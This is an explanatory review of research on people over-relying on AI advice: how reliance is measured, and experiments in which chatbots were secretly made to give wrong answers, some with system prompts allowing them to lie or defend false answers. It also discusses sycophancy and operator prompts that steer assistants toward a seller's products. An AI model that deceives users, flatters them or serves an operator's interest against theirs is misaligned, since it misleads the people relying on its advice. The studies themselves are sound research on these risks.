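# Over-reliance on AI advice when the assistant's goals or beliefs differ from the user's

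## How reliance on advice is measured, and how an adviser can diverge from its user

Over-reliance on AI advice means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong and the user's own judgement, or a check the user could feasibly have made, would have done better. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots existed. It has spread beyond these settings since people began asking everyday questions of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (programs that produce text in reply to a request). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare, education and personal life among the areas where people now trust such models with important decisions.

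Suppose a woman with £10,000 in savings asks an assistant where to invest it, and it recommends a share fund. The recommendation may contain a plain mistake, such as listing a fee that the fund stopped charging last year. It may also serve an aim other than hers, which is called goal divergence, for instance because the bank that runs the chatbot has instructed it to mention the bank's own products. Or it may rest on a belief she doesn't share, which is called belief divergence. For example, the assistant may assume that shares will do better than property over the next ten years, while she believes the opposite and informed people hold both opinions. Belief divergence also includes disagreements about plain facts. All three cases look the same to her because she sees only the name of a fund and a few fluent reasons.

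### Where a model's goals and beliefs come from

"Goals" and "beliefs" are shorthand here for regularities in what a model writes. Some come from the training text. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model learns from massive amounts of internet data by predicting the next word. Common opinions and errors in that text can resurface in the model's answers. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, so that it gives more of the kind of answer raters prefer. According to the research that Ibrahim and colleagues review, raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and this training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to support the user's stated view whatever its merits. A model can thus end up giving answers that win the user's approval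 rather than serve the user's interest, without anyone having planned it. Finally, the operator (the company that offers the assistant) gives the model instructions in a system prompt, which the user normally does not see. The bank's instruction to the savings chatbot would be part of this prompt.

A model's opinions can change with how the request is framed, so one cannot simply look them up in advance. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models (OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data could not show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 91.7 to 100% of their answers when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7 to 18.3% when asked for practical advice on the same figures. A short request to reconsider the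 causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4 to 100% of cases. The woman with the savings is asking for practical advice, so she will probably get a less cautious answer.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a similar gap in an experiment on charitable giving. When a language model was asked to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries. But people who had discussed the decision with the model donated no differently from people who had a human adviser or none.

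### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

A user defers to the assistant when she adopts its answer in place of her own judgement, which can be wise. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier definitions of over-reliance. One counts any acceptance of an incorrect recommendation, while the other counts it only if the person would have chosen better alone. The stricter definition is fairer to users, since someone who had no means of checking a wrong answer was not careless to follow it.

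All these terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two do not always match. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that people's ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether they rely on an AI appropriately.

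Earlier research found that people sometimes rely on automated advice too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced 94 of every 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six directives that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the instruments were always accurate. They still did better overall than the unaided group, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised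 them by 86.6%. Other researchers found people too reluctant to rely on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which experts and laypeople often choose a human forecast over a better one from an algorithm. Then Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported six experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which Logg and colleagues found hurt their accuracy. A meta-analysis of 163 studies, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), partly reconciles these results. It found that people prefer AI where they think it more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer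 the human. However, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it against the available evidence and their own assessment.

### Weight of advice

The older of the two standard measures comes from judge-adviser experiments. A participant (the judge) estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that she closes:

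weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a user first estimates 400 km, the adviser says 500 km and the user settles on 430 km, the weight on the advice is 30/100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who seemed good. All three figures are below 50%, which means people gave their own estimates more weight than the adviser's. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and it usually makes judgments less accurate. For example, if the true distance is 450 km, the judge says 400 and the adviser says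 520, their average of 460 is closer than either estimate because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. Bailey and colleagues therefore treat a weight of 0.5, or moving halfway, as reasonable, provided that the estimates are independent and the advice is well-intentioned.

People also tend to underuse advice from artificial advisers. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial agents of differing skill. Participants adjusted to each agent's quality, but they gave their own judgement too much weight even after being told how accurate they and the agent were. They missed out on the most benefit when the agent was good. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts with simultaneous recommendations from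 a personal AI and a company's AI, and gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean weight on advice and cites an earlier warning that such a mean can hide a mixture of strategies. For example, the mean is also 0.3 when three people adopt the advice outright and seven ignore it. The weight also doesn't distinguish over-reliance from sensible reliance, since a weight of 1 is ideal when the adviser is exactly right.

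### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

For questions with a right answer, Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates. The participant answers, sees the advice and answers again. Then:

- relative AI reliance = cases where the user was wrong, the advice was right and the user switched to it, divided by all cases where the user was wrong and the advice right
- relative self-reliance = cases where the user was right, the advice was wrong and the user kept her answer, divided by all cases where the user was right and the advice wrong

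Cases in which the advice matches the user's first answer drop out, because nobody can see whether she then relied on the adviser or on herself. The traditional method counts them. As Raees and Papangelis show, the two methods therefore label the same behaviour differently:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional label | Label under the paired rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
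| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |

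The last row matters most when comparing studies. If a user was already wrong and the assistant agreed, the traditional method counts the case as over-reliance, while the other method does not count it at all. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten use the traditional method, ten use the other, and two use a third.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates in a task where participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. The advice came from an older kind of text classifier than today's language models, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. In the control group of 100 people, the rate of switching to right advice was 29.59% and the rate of resisting wrong advice was 71.87%. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But it also means that people gave up a right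 answer for wrong advice 28.13% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They therefore seem to have resisted wrong advice mostly because they were reluctant to follow advice in general.

People do not always resist AI advice so strongly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in only 40.0% of cases, and in 37.7% when the advice came with an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tasks are too different from the hotel reviews for a direct comparison, but the results show that no single figure describes how readily people defer.

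### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose a user faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. She gets 60 right on her own, and the assistant gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, meaning that the assistant is as likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong as on the ones she gets right. Then both are right on 48 questions (0.6 × 0.8 × 100), only she is right on 12, only the assistant is right on 32, and both are wrong on 8.

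If she always follows the assistant, she gets 80 questions right. If she could tell who was right whenever they disagreed, she would get 48 + 32 + 12 = 92, which is 12 more than she gets by deferring uncritically. If she ignores the assistant altogether, she gets only 60, which is 32 fewer than 92.

Her score is 48 + 32*a* + 12*b*, where *a* is the rate of switching to right advice and *b* is the rate of resisting wrong advice. With the rates from the hotel reviews, she scores about 66, which is a little better than working alone but well below the 80 she would get by always following the assistant. To beat 80, she can reject no more than 11 of the assistant's 32 useful corrections, even if she resists its wrong advice all 12 times.

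The user and the assistant disagree on 44 questions, and the assistant is right on 32 of them, or 73%. Without some clue about the particular question, the user's best policy is to accept the assistant's answer whenever they disagree, so it is not enough to tell users to be more sceptical. Schemmer and colleagues make the more general point that judging advice case by case helps only if the person can detect a pattern in the adviser's errors. Otherwise, the person should always follow an adviser that is better on average than they are, and never follow one that is worse.

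### What disagreement is worth

In the example, the assistant helps only on the 32 questions where it corrects the user. An adviser with the same knowledge and reasoning as the user would give the same answers she does, so its advice would add nothing. Belief divergence is therefore the source of both the help and the harm, because the assistant also disagrees with the user on the 12 questions where it could talk her out of a right answer.

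The less her errors overlap with the assistant's, the more she can gain by staying critical. If the assistant were right on every question she gets right and on 20 more, she would lose nothing by following it blindly, and 80 correct answers would be the most she could reach. If the two never erred on the same question, she could get all 100 right by always recognizing which of them was correct. A user who knows something the assistant does not, such as her own circumstances, has the most to lose by deferring.

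When an assistant's goals differ from the user's, its errors lean in one direction, and averaging its advice with the user's own estimate protects against this slant much less than against honest error. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is worth £7,600. A neutral adviser would say £8,000, but the dealer's assistant says £9,000. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.5, she arrives at £8,300 instead of the £7,800 she would have reached with neutral advice, so her estimate includes half of the £1,000 that the dealer's interest added. High overall accuracy offers little reassurance, because an assistant can be right on 80 questions in 100 and still make most of its 20 errors on the ones where the seller's money is at stake.

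Schemmer and colleagues thought this problem was receding. They contrasted a financial adviser who steers clients towards products that raise his bonus with AI advisers built to improve the client's decisions. This contrast may hold for a tool that a hospital commissions for its own doctors, but it holds less well for a chatbot that a seller has configured with a system prompt.

When an assistant's answer differs from the user's own, she cannot tell from that answer alone whether the assistant has better information or a bias. The advice "Buy this fund" would be worded the same way in either case. If she knows the direction of the bias, she can discount for it, and formal models of biased advisers describe in detail how this works. But a chatbot's user often does not know that there is a bias.

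### Questions without an answer key

Both measures require a clear moment of decision, and the paired rates also require a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that conversations with a language model often have neither. Influence builds up over many turns, an answer may be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and advice about a career or a relationship has no known right answer. They suggest measuring outcomes instead, such as whether the user reached her goal, days or weeks later if necessary.

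On contested questions, the broader concept of epistemic risk is more useful. This is the risk of ending up with false beliefs, unfounded confidence or unexamined opinions, and it can arise even when nobody can show that the advice was wrong. Much of it concerns calibration, the match between a person's confidence or trust and actual accuracy. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is warranted. They argue that a long run of satisfactory answers increases reliance faster than it increases the justification for it, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct the gap. They present this as a perspective and do not estimate how common it is.

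When a conversation about facts has no clear moment of decision, researchers can measure reliance by planting errors in the assistant's replies and checking how many end up in the user's work. Liu and colleagues inserted plausible misinformation into the replies of a chatbot based on GPT-4, which 77 people used to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They then scored how much of the misinformation appeared in each person's finished work. People who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to skip the task instructions and copy whole passages. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked a follow-up question and then accepted it anyway.

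## Puzzle experiments: following a chatbot that is often wrong

To measure the harm done by wrong advice, researchers have to compare people who get right advice, wrong advice and no advice on the same questions. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) made this comparison in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once and the right one takes some thought. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together and the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, how much is the pen? The tempting answer is 20p, but the right one is 10p.

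Each puzzle came with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions, varied at random between puzzles, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. These instructions worked much like an operator's system prompt, and participants knew as little about them as an ordinary user would.

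### What right and wrong advice did

In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it had the right answer and 31.5% where it had the wrong one. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

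Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but did not mention that this rate covers only cases where they had consulted the chatbot. Of all the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on 52.8% and so followed it on about 42%.

Even the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, so some participants would have given it anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because it counts only the right answers that people lost. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, wrong advice lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 46.

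Shaw and Nave didn't collect a first answer before the advice, so one can only estimate how often participants switched to right advice and resisted wrong advice. If right advice never spoiled a right answer and wrong advice never corrected a mistake, participants took up right advice on 46% of the puzzles they would otherwise have got wrong, and kept the right answer despite wrong advice on 69% of those they would have got right alone. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, the rates were about 30% and 72%. The puzzle solvers therefore made better use of right advice and were about as good at resisting wrong advice. Some of this may not reflect how they judged the advice, since people who could solve a puzzle had less reason to open the chat.

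### Time pressure, pay and trust

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants attempted one randomly chosen puzzle without the chatbot. The time limit lowered accuracy on this puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%, and on the puzzles with the chatbot from 51.9% to 38.9%. Hurried participants opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without the limit, and followed wrong advice about as often as the others (72.3% compared with 74.6%). But they were worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across all three experiments, participants who had consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, compared with 6.2% under the time limit.

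When the chatbot was right, its help more than made up for the lack of time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. These people chose to use it, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). So the pay and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas a general warning to be sceptical might have led them to reject some right advice as well.

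However, the incentives also made people much better at solving puzzles on their own, raising their unaided accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. With a wrong chatbot, the paid group got 45.5% right, 18.7 points below its unaided score. The unpaid group got 30.7% right, 11.7 points below. By this measure, wrong advice hurt motivated people at least as much, because they had more right answers to lose. The comparison is rough because each person attempted only one puzzle unaided. The experiment also combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Feedback gave participants a chance to learn during the session that the chatbot made mistakes, which pay alone would not have done.

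People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, a person whose trust score was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. People with higher scores on a two-minute intelligence test followed wrong advice less often. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) presents trust as the cause. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have trusted the chatbot more because they never noticed its mistakes.

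### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the result. Psychologists often distinguish two systems of thinking, fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3". According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider AI as influential in today's decisions as the other two.

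The word "surrender" suggests a loss, but on average participants gained from having the chatbot. In the first experiment it was right about half the time, so their overall accuracy was the average of 71.0% and 31.5%, or about 51%. That is above the 45.8% of people working alone. The other experiments mostly gave the same result:

| Condition | Right answers alone (%) | Right answers with the chatbot (%) | Difference (points) |
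|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 51.3 | +5.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 51.9 | +5.0 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 38.9 | +6.3 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 49.6 | +7.2 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 63.3 | −0.9 |

Only the participants who were both paid and given feedback did not benefit from the chatbot, because they were already right more often than the chatbot, which was right half the time. If participants in the first experiment had behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, one that was right on 36% of the puzzles would have neither raised nor lowered their scores. With one that was right on 90%, they would have scored about 67%.

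Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". They note that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy, for instance when assessing risks or working with large amounts of data. They object that users may not know when or why they have deferred.

The harm in these experiments came from participants' difficulty in telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They chose when to consult it and when to believe it, and scored 51%, only slightly more than the 50% they would have scored by copying it every time. If they had kept the full benefit of its right answers and done as well as people working alone when it was wrong, they would have scored about 58%.

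Participants with the chatbot also gained more confidence than accuracy. At the end of the first experiment, they rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Their confidence was 11.7 points higher, but their accuracy was only 5.5 points higher. If one reads the ratings as estimates of the percentage of right answers, people working alone overestimated themselves by about 20 points and people with the chatbot by about 26. Confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave participants more wrong answers. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, confidence was 82.2 with the chatbot and 77.5 without it, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, a participant who was 10 points more confident in an answer had 22% higher odds of being right.

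We also can't tell from the data how much people thought. In 73.2% of the cases across the three experiments where people consulted a wrong chatbot, they gave its answer, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. That count includes anyone who relied on the wrong advice but had not stopped thinking, such as someone who worked on the puzzle, arrived at the tempting answer and opened the chat to confirm it, or someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

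### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The puzzle solvers had to give an answer, but in everyday life people can often admit ignorance and postpone the decision. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants each got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants never learned which model it was.

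The first experiment used the live model, which failed to reply to about 10% of requests. The later ones showed replies that the researchers had recorded from it. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically next to every question, as AI summaries do in search engines, while in the others participants had to ask for it. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for "I don't know". The results, as percentages of all questions, were:

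| Study | Payment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 35.7 | 6.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | None | 43.6 | 2.6 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | None | 17.3 | 1.4 | 27.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | For accuracy | 21.1 | 1.8 | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| 3 | None | 31.7 | 1.7 | 27.8 | 10.5 |
| 3 | For accuracy | 40.7 | 7.8 | 26.9 | 16.0 |
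| 4 (automatic advice) | None | 34.5 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 (automatic advice) | For accuracy | 39.3 | 7.1 | 27.1 | 14.3 |

In every experiment, access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. It also reduced the share of right answers, from 27.5% to 9.2% across the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, people must have given up answers that they knew or could have reached. If they had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, the share of right answers would have stayed the same. The unpaid participants did no better than someone who copied every reply, who would have scored about 11% because two of the 18 recorded replies contained a colour that the researchers accepted as right.

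Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, about two and a half times as high. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, nearly twice as high. According to the abstract, people with AI were correct about a third as often while their confidence "nearly doubled". This combines an accuracy figure from the unpaid groups with a confidence figure that fits only the paid ones. The "I don't know" answers, about which people presumably felt little confidence, explain only a small part of the increase. Even if the unpaid participants without AI had rated all of these at zero, their confidence in their actual answers would have averaged about 36, compared with 75.9 for those with AI.

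### What payment changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this weakening in any of the three experiments. In Study 2, where the payments were explained only once, at the start, payment had no significant effect on "I don't know" answers with or without AI. In Study 3, where the rule was repeated at every question, payment raised these answers by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. Paid participants also asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.27) and got more answers right when they had AI. Because participants received no feedback, these results suggest that having something at stake is enough to make people somewhat more careful.

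The remaining gap cost them money. With these payments, answering makes sense only if one is more than 50% sure, and someone who answered "I don't know" every time would lose nothing. Based on the averages for Study 3, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that. If they believed from experience that chatbots are usually right, giving the chatbot's answer was a reasonable bet even with money at stake. That belief is not foolish, since GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were often right on five of the same six questions when the researchers tested them in July 2026, though all three failed on the hardest one. Participants in the unpaid groups lost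 nothing by answering wrong, so they had no reason to hold back a guess.

That people stopped answering "I don't know" is therefore weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems. Under the strict definition, a person over-relies only if her own judgement or a feasible check would have done better. People who gave up right answers, on about 18 in every 100 questions, meet this definition. So do the paid participants who had reason to doubt the advice and could have protected their money by declining to answer. The definition applies less clearly to someone who had no idea about the turtle and repeated the only information she had.

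### The Epistemia argument

Marcoccia and colleagues interpret their results using "Epistemia", a concept that two of them had developed earlier. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes it as a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". That paper is conceptual, with no experiment.

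They argue that the way a language model predicts the next word does not separate true continuations from false ones, so it will produce a fluent answer whether or not the answer is well founded. With a traditional search engine, users had to compare documents and decide which to believe, but a chatbot removes this step by returning a single finished answer. In their view, users then take the answer's fluency as a sign that someone has done the evaluating, and feel the confidence that would normally come from having done it themselves.

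The claim about machines is more disputable than the claim about users. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that access to documents and tools makes a model more convincing but not more knowledgeable. But such access can also make its answers more accurate, which leaves a user who relies on them better informed even if the model "knows" nothing. Models also don't always commit to an answer. When asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that the figurehead changes from album to album and asked which one the user meant. The claim about users does not depend on any of this, because a fluent human expert could give people unearned confidence too.

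The film experiments fit that claim. People with AI answered more questions, felt surer and were right less often. But no group saw the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant wording, or from a person instead of an AI, so the experiments can't show that fluency caused these results. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest two other possible explanations, that people trust AI and that having an answer at hand makes it seem easier to commit to one. They also didn't record whether participants looked anything up elsewhere.

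A high confidence rating also doesn't necessarily mean that people felt they knew the answer themselves, since they may just have been confident in the chatbot. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) separated the two by asking people who were planning events, such as a camping trip, how confident they were in themselves and in the AI. When 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice from GPT-4 or not, the advice raised both kinds of confidence. The rise in self-confidence is closer to a feeling of knowing, although the advice in that task was mostly useful. In an earlier experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see advice from which one important step had been secretly removed. Only 15% of the plans made with advice included this step, compared with 30% of those made without it, but the plans made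 with advice were about twice as complete overall.

Advice does not always make people more confident. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about short online videos. Some had an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash, and for one group it began giving wrong answers in the last of three rounds. Confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with and without the assistant, which left little room for it to rise, and it stayed there when the assistant became deceptive. As in the other two experiments, people could not tell from their confidence that the advice was wrong.

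### How far the results carry over

To measure the effect of wrong advice, the researchers all made the AI wrong far more often than people would normally expect. As a result, we can't infer much from the average results about whether people are better off with an assistant in daily life. It's more informative to take the loss when the assistant is wrong and multiply it by how often assistants are actually wrong on that kind of question. As models improve, this expected loss should shrink for questions of fact and logic, provided that people don't become less careful.

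Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right. People might defer even more readily to such an AI, and with good reason, but they would then miss more of its rare mistakes. The students in Skitka's study, for example, missed many of the events that their mostly reliable aid failed to announce.

Advice is also much easier to check in some tasks than in others. A puzzle solver can check it with a little arithmetic, but someone who has forgotten a film has to look it up. In the video experiment, people who had not watched the relevant part were right only about 20% of the time with the deceptive assistant, 29 to 32 points less than people who had not watched it either but had no assistant. Among people who had watched it, the assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. They had chosen to watch,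 so they may have been more careful in general, but the size of the difference suggests that seeing the evidence protects people well. For many decisions people consult an assistant about, such as where to invest savings, no such evidence is available at the time.

Finally, the errors in the puzzle experiments served nobody's interest. They fell at random, and the chatbot's right answers, which it gave half the time, made up for them. A seller's chatbot would make its errors where money is at stake, so its right answers elsewhere would not make up for them. Shaw and Nave did not test that case, but their participants had difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, so there is little reason to think that users would notice.

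## Repeated use: whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

Most participants in the puzzle experiments used the chatbot in only one session and never learned how often it was wrong. Someone who uses the same assistant every day could notice its mistakes and rely on it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether this happens.

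### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question was whether a bath full to the brim will spill over when a block of ice floating in it melts (it won't). The researchers had chosen hard questions, and participants got about half right, no better than guessing.

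Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and mostly GPT-5 in the fourth, where some participants got a human instead. A system prompt gave the model an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

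The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It defended the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant's own answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, so the share of people who switched to its answer shows how far they trusted it by then. Some groups also got feedback, meaning that they saw the right answer after every conversation. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of people who switched in the fifth conversation, by the adviser's record in the first four:

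| Experiment | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3, conversation | 95% | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| 3, conversation | 95% | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3, one-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3, one-line hint | 95% | No | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4, GPT-5 | 90% | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
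| 4, human adviser | 90% | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

### What feedback changed

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to feedback or no feedback. The fifth conversation was about the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 21% followed the one that had been wrong in all four. Participants who never saw the right answers trusted the bad adviser about as much as the good one, with 48% following the bad one and 38% the good one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

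Feedback made people less likely to follow the bad adviser (21% instead of 48%) but more likely to follow the good adviser into a mistake (67% instead of 38%). Averaged over the two advisers, the share of people who gave up a right answer was about the same with feedback (44%) as without it (43%). People learned which adviser to trust, but this did not help them spot that adviser's false claims. They could come to trust a seller's chatbot in the same way if it is wrong only when money is at stake.

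In the first experiment, the fifth conversation was about a question on which participants were very unsure, and 61% followed the adviser that had never been right. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance, so the adviser's influence was smaller than the 61% suggests. But when there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Most participants followed this adviser even though they had noticed it was poor and rated their willingness to follow it in real life at 2.5 out of 7.

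Participants could not tell whether the adviser was wrong by mistake or on purpose. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made errors at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The distinction matters to a user whose assistant serves someone else. If she attributes a bad recommendation to ordinary error, she has no reason to be more careful about the operator's own products than about anything else.

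Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In the fourth experiment, 83% of people switched to GPT-5's answer when it contradicted them in the first conversation. After four correct conversations, 90% did, which was not significantly higher. The third experiment fits this conclusion less well, because people were much more likely to follow a good adviser if they had seen proof that it was good. This suggests that a good track record can add to trust when people start out sure of their own answer.

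### How a good record can mislead

The paper prints one conversation in which the adviser, after being right four times, talks a participant out of a correct answer. An invented exchange shows how the four earlier conversations lead up to this. It uses one of the paper's questions, whether there are more legal arrangements of a chessboard or more atoms in the universe, which came up in the fifth conversation of the third experiment more often than any other question.

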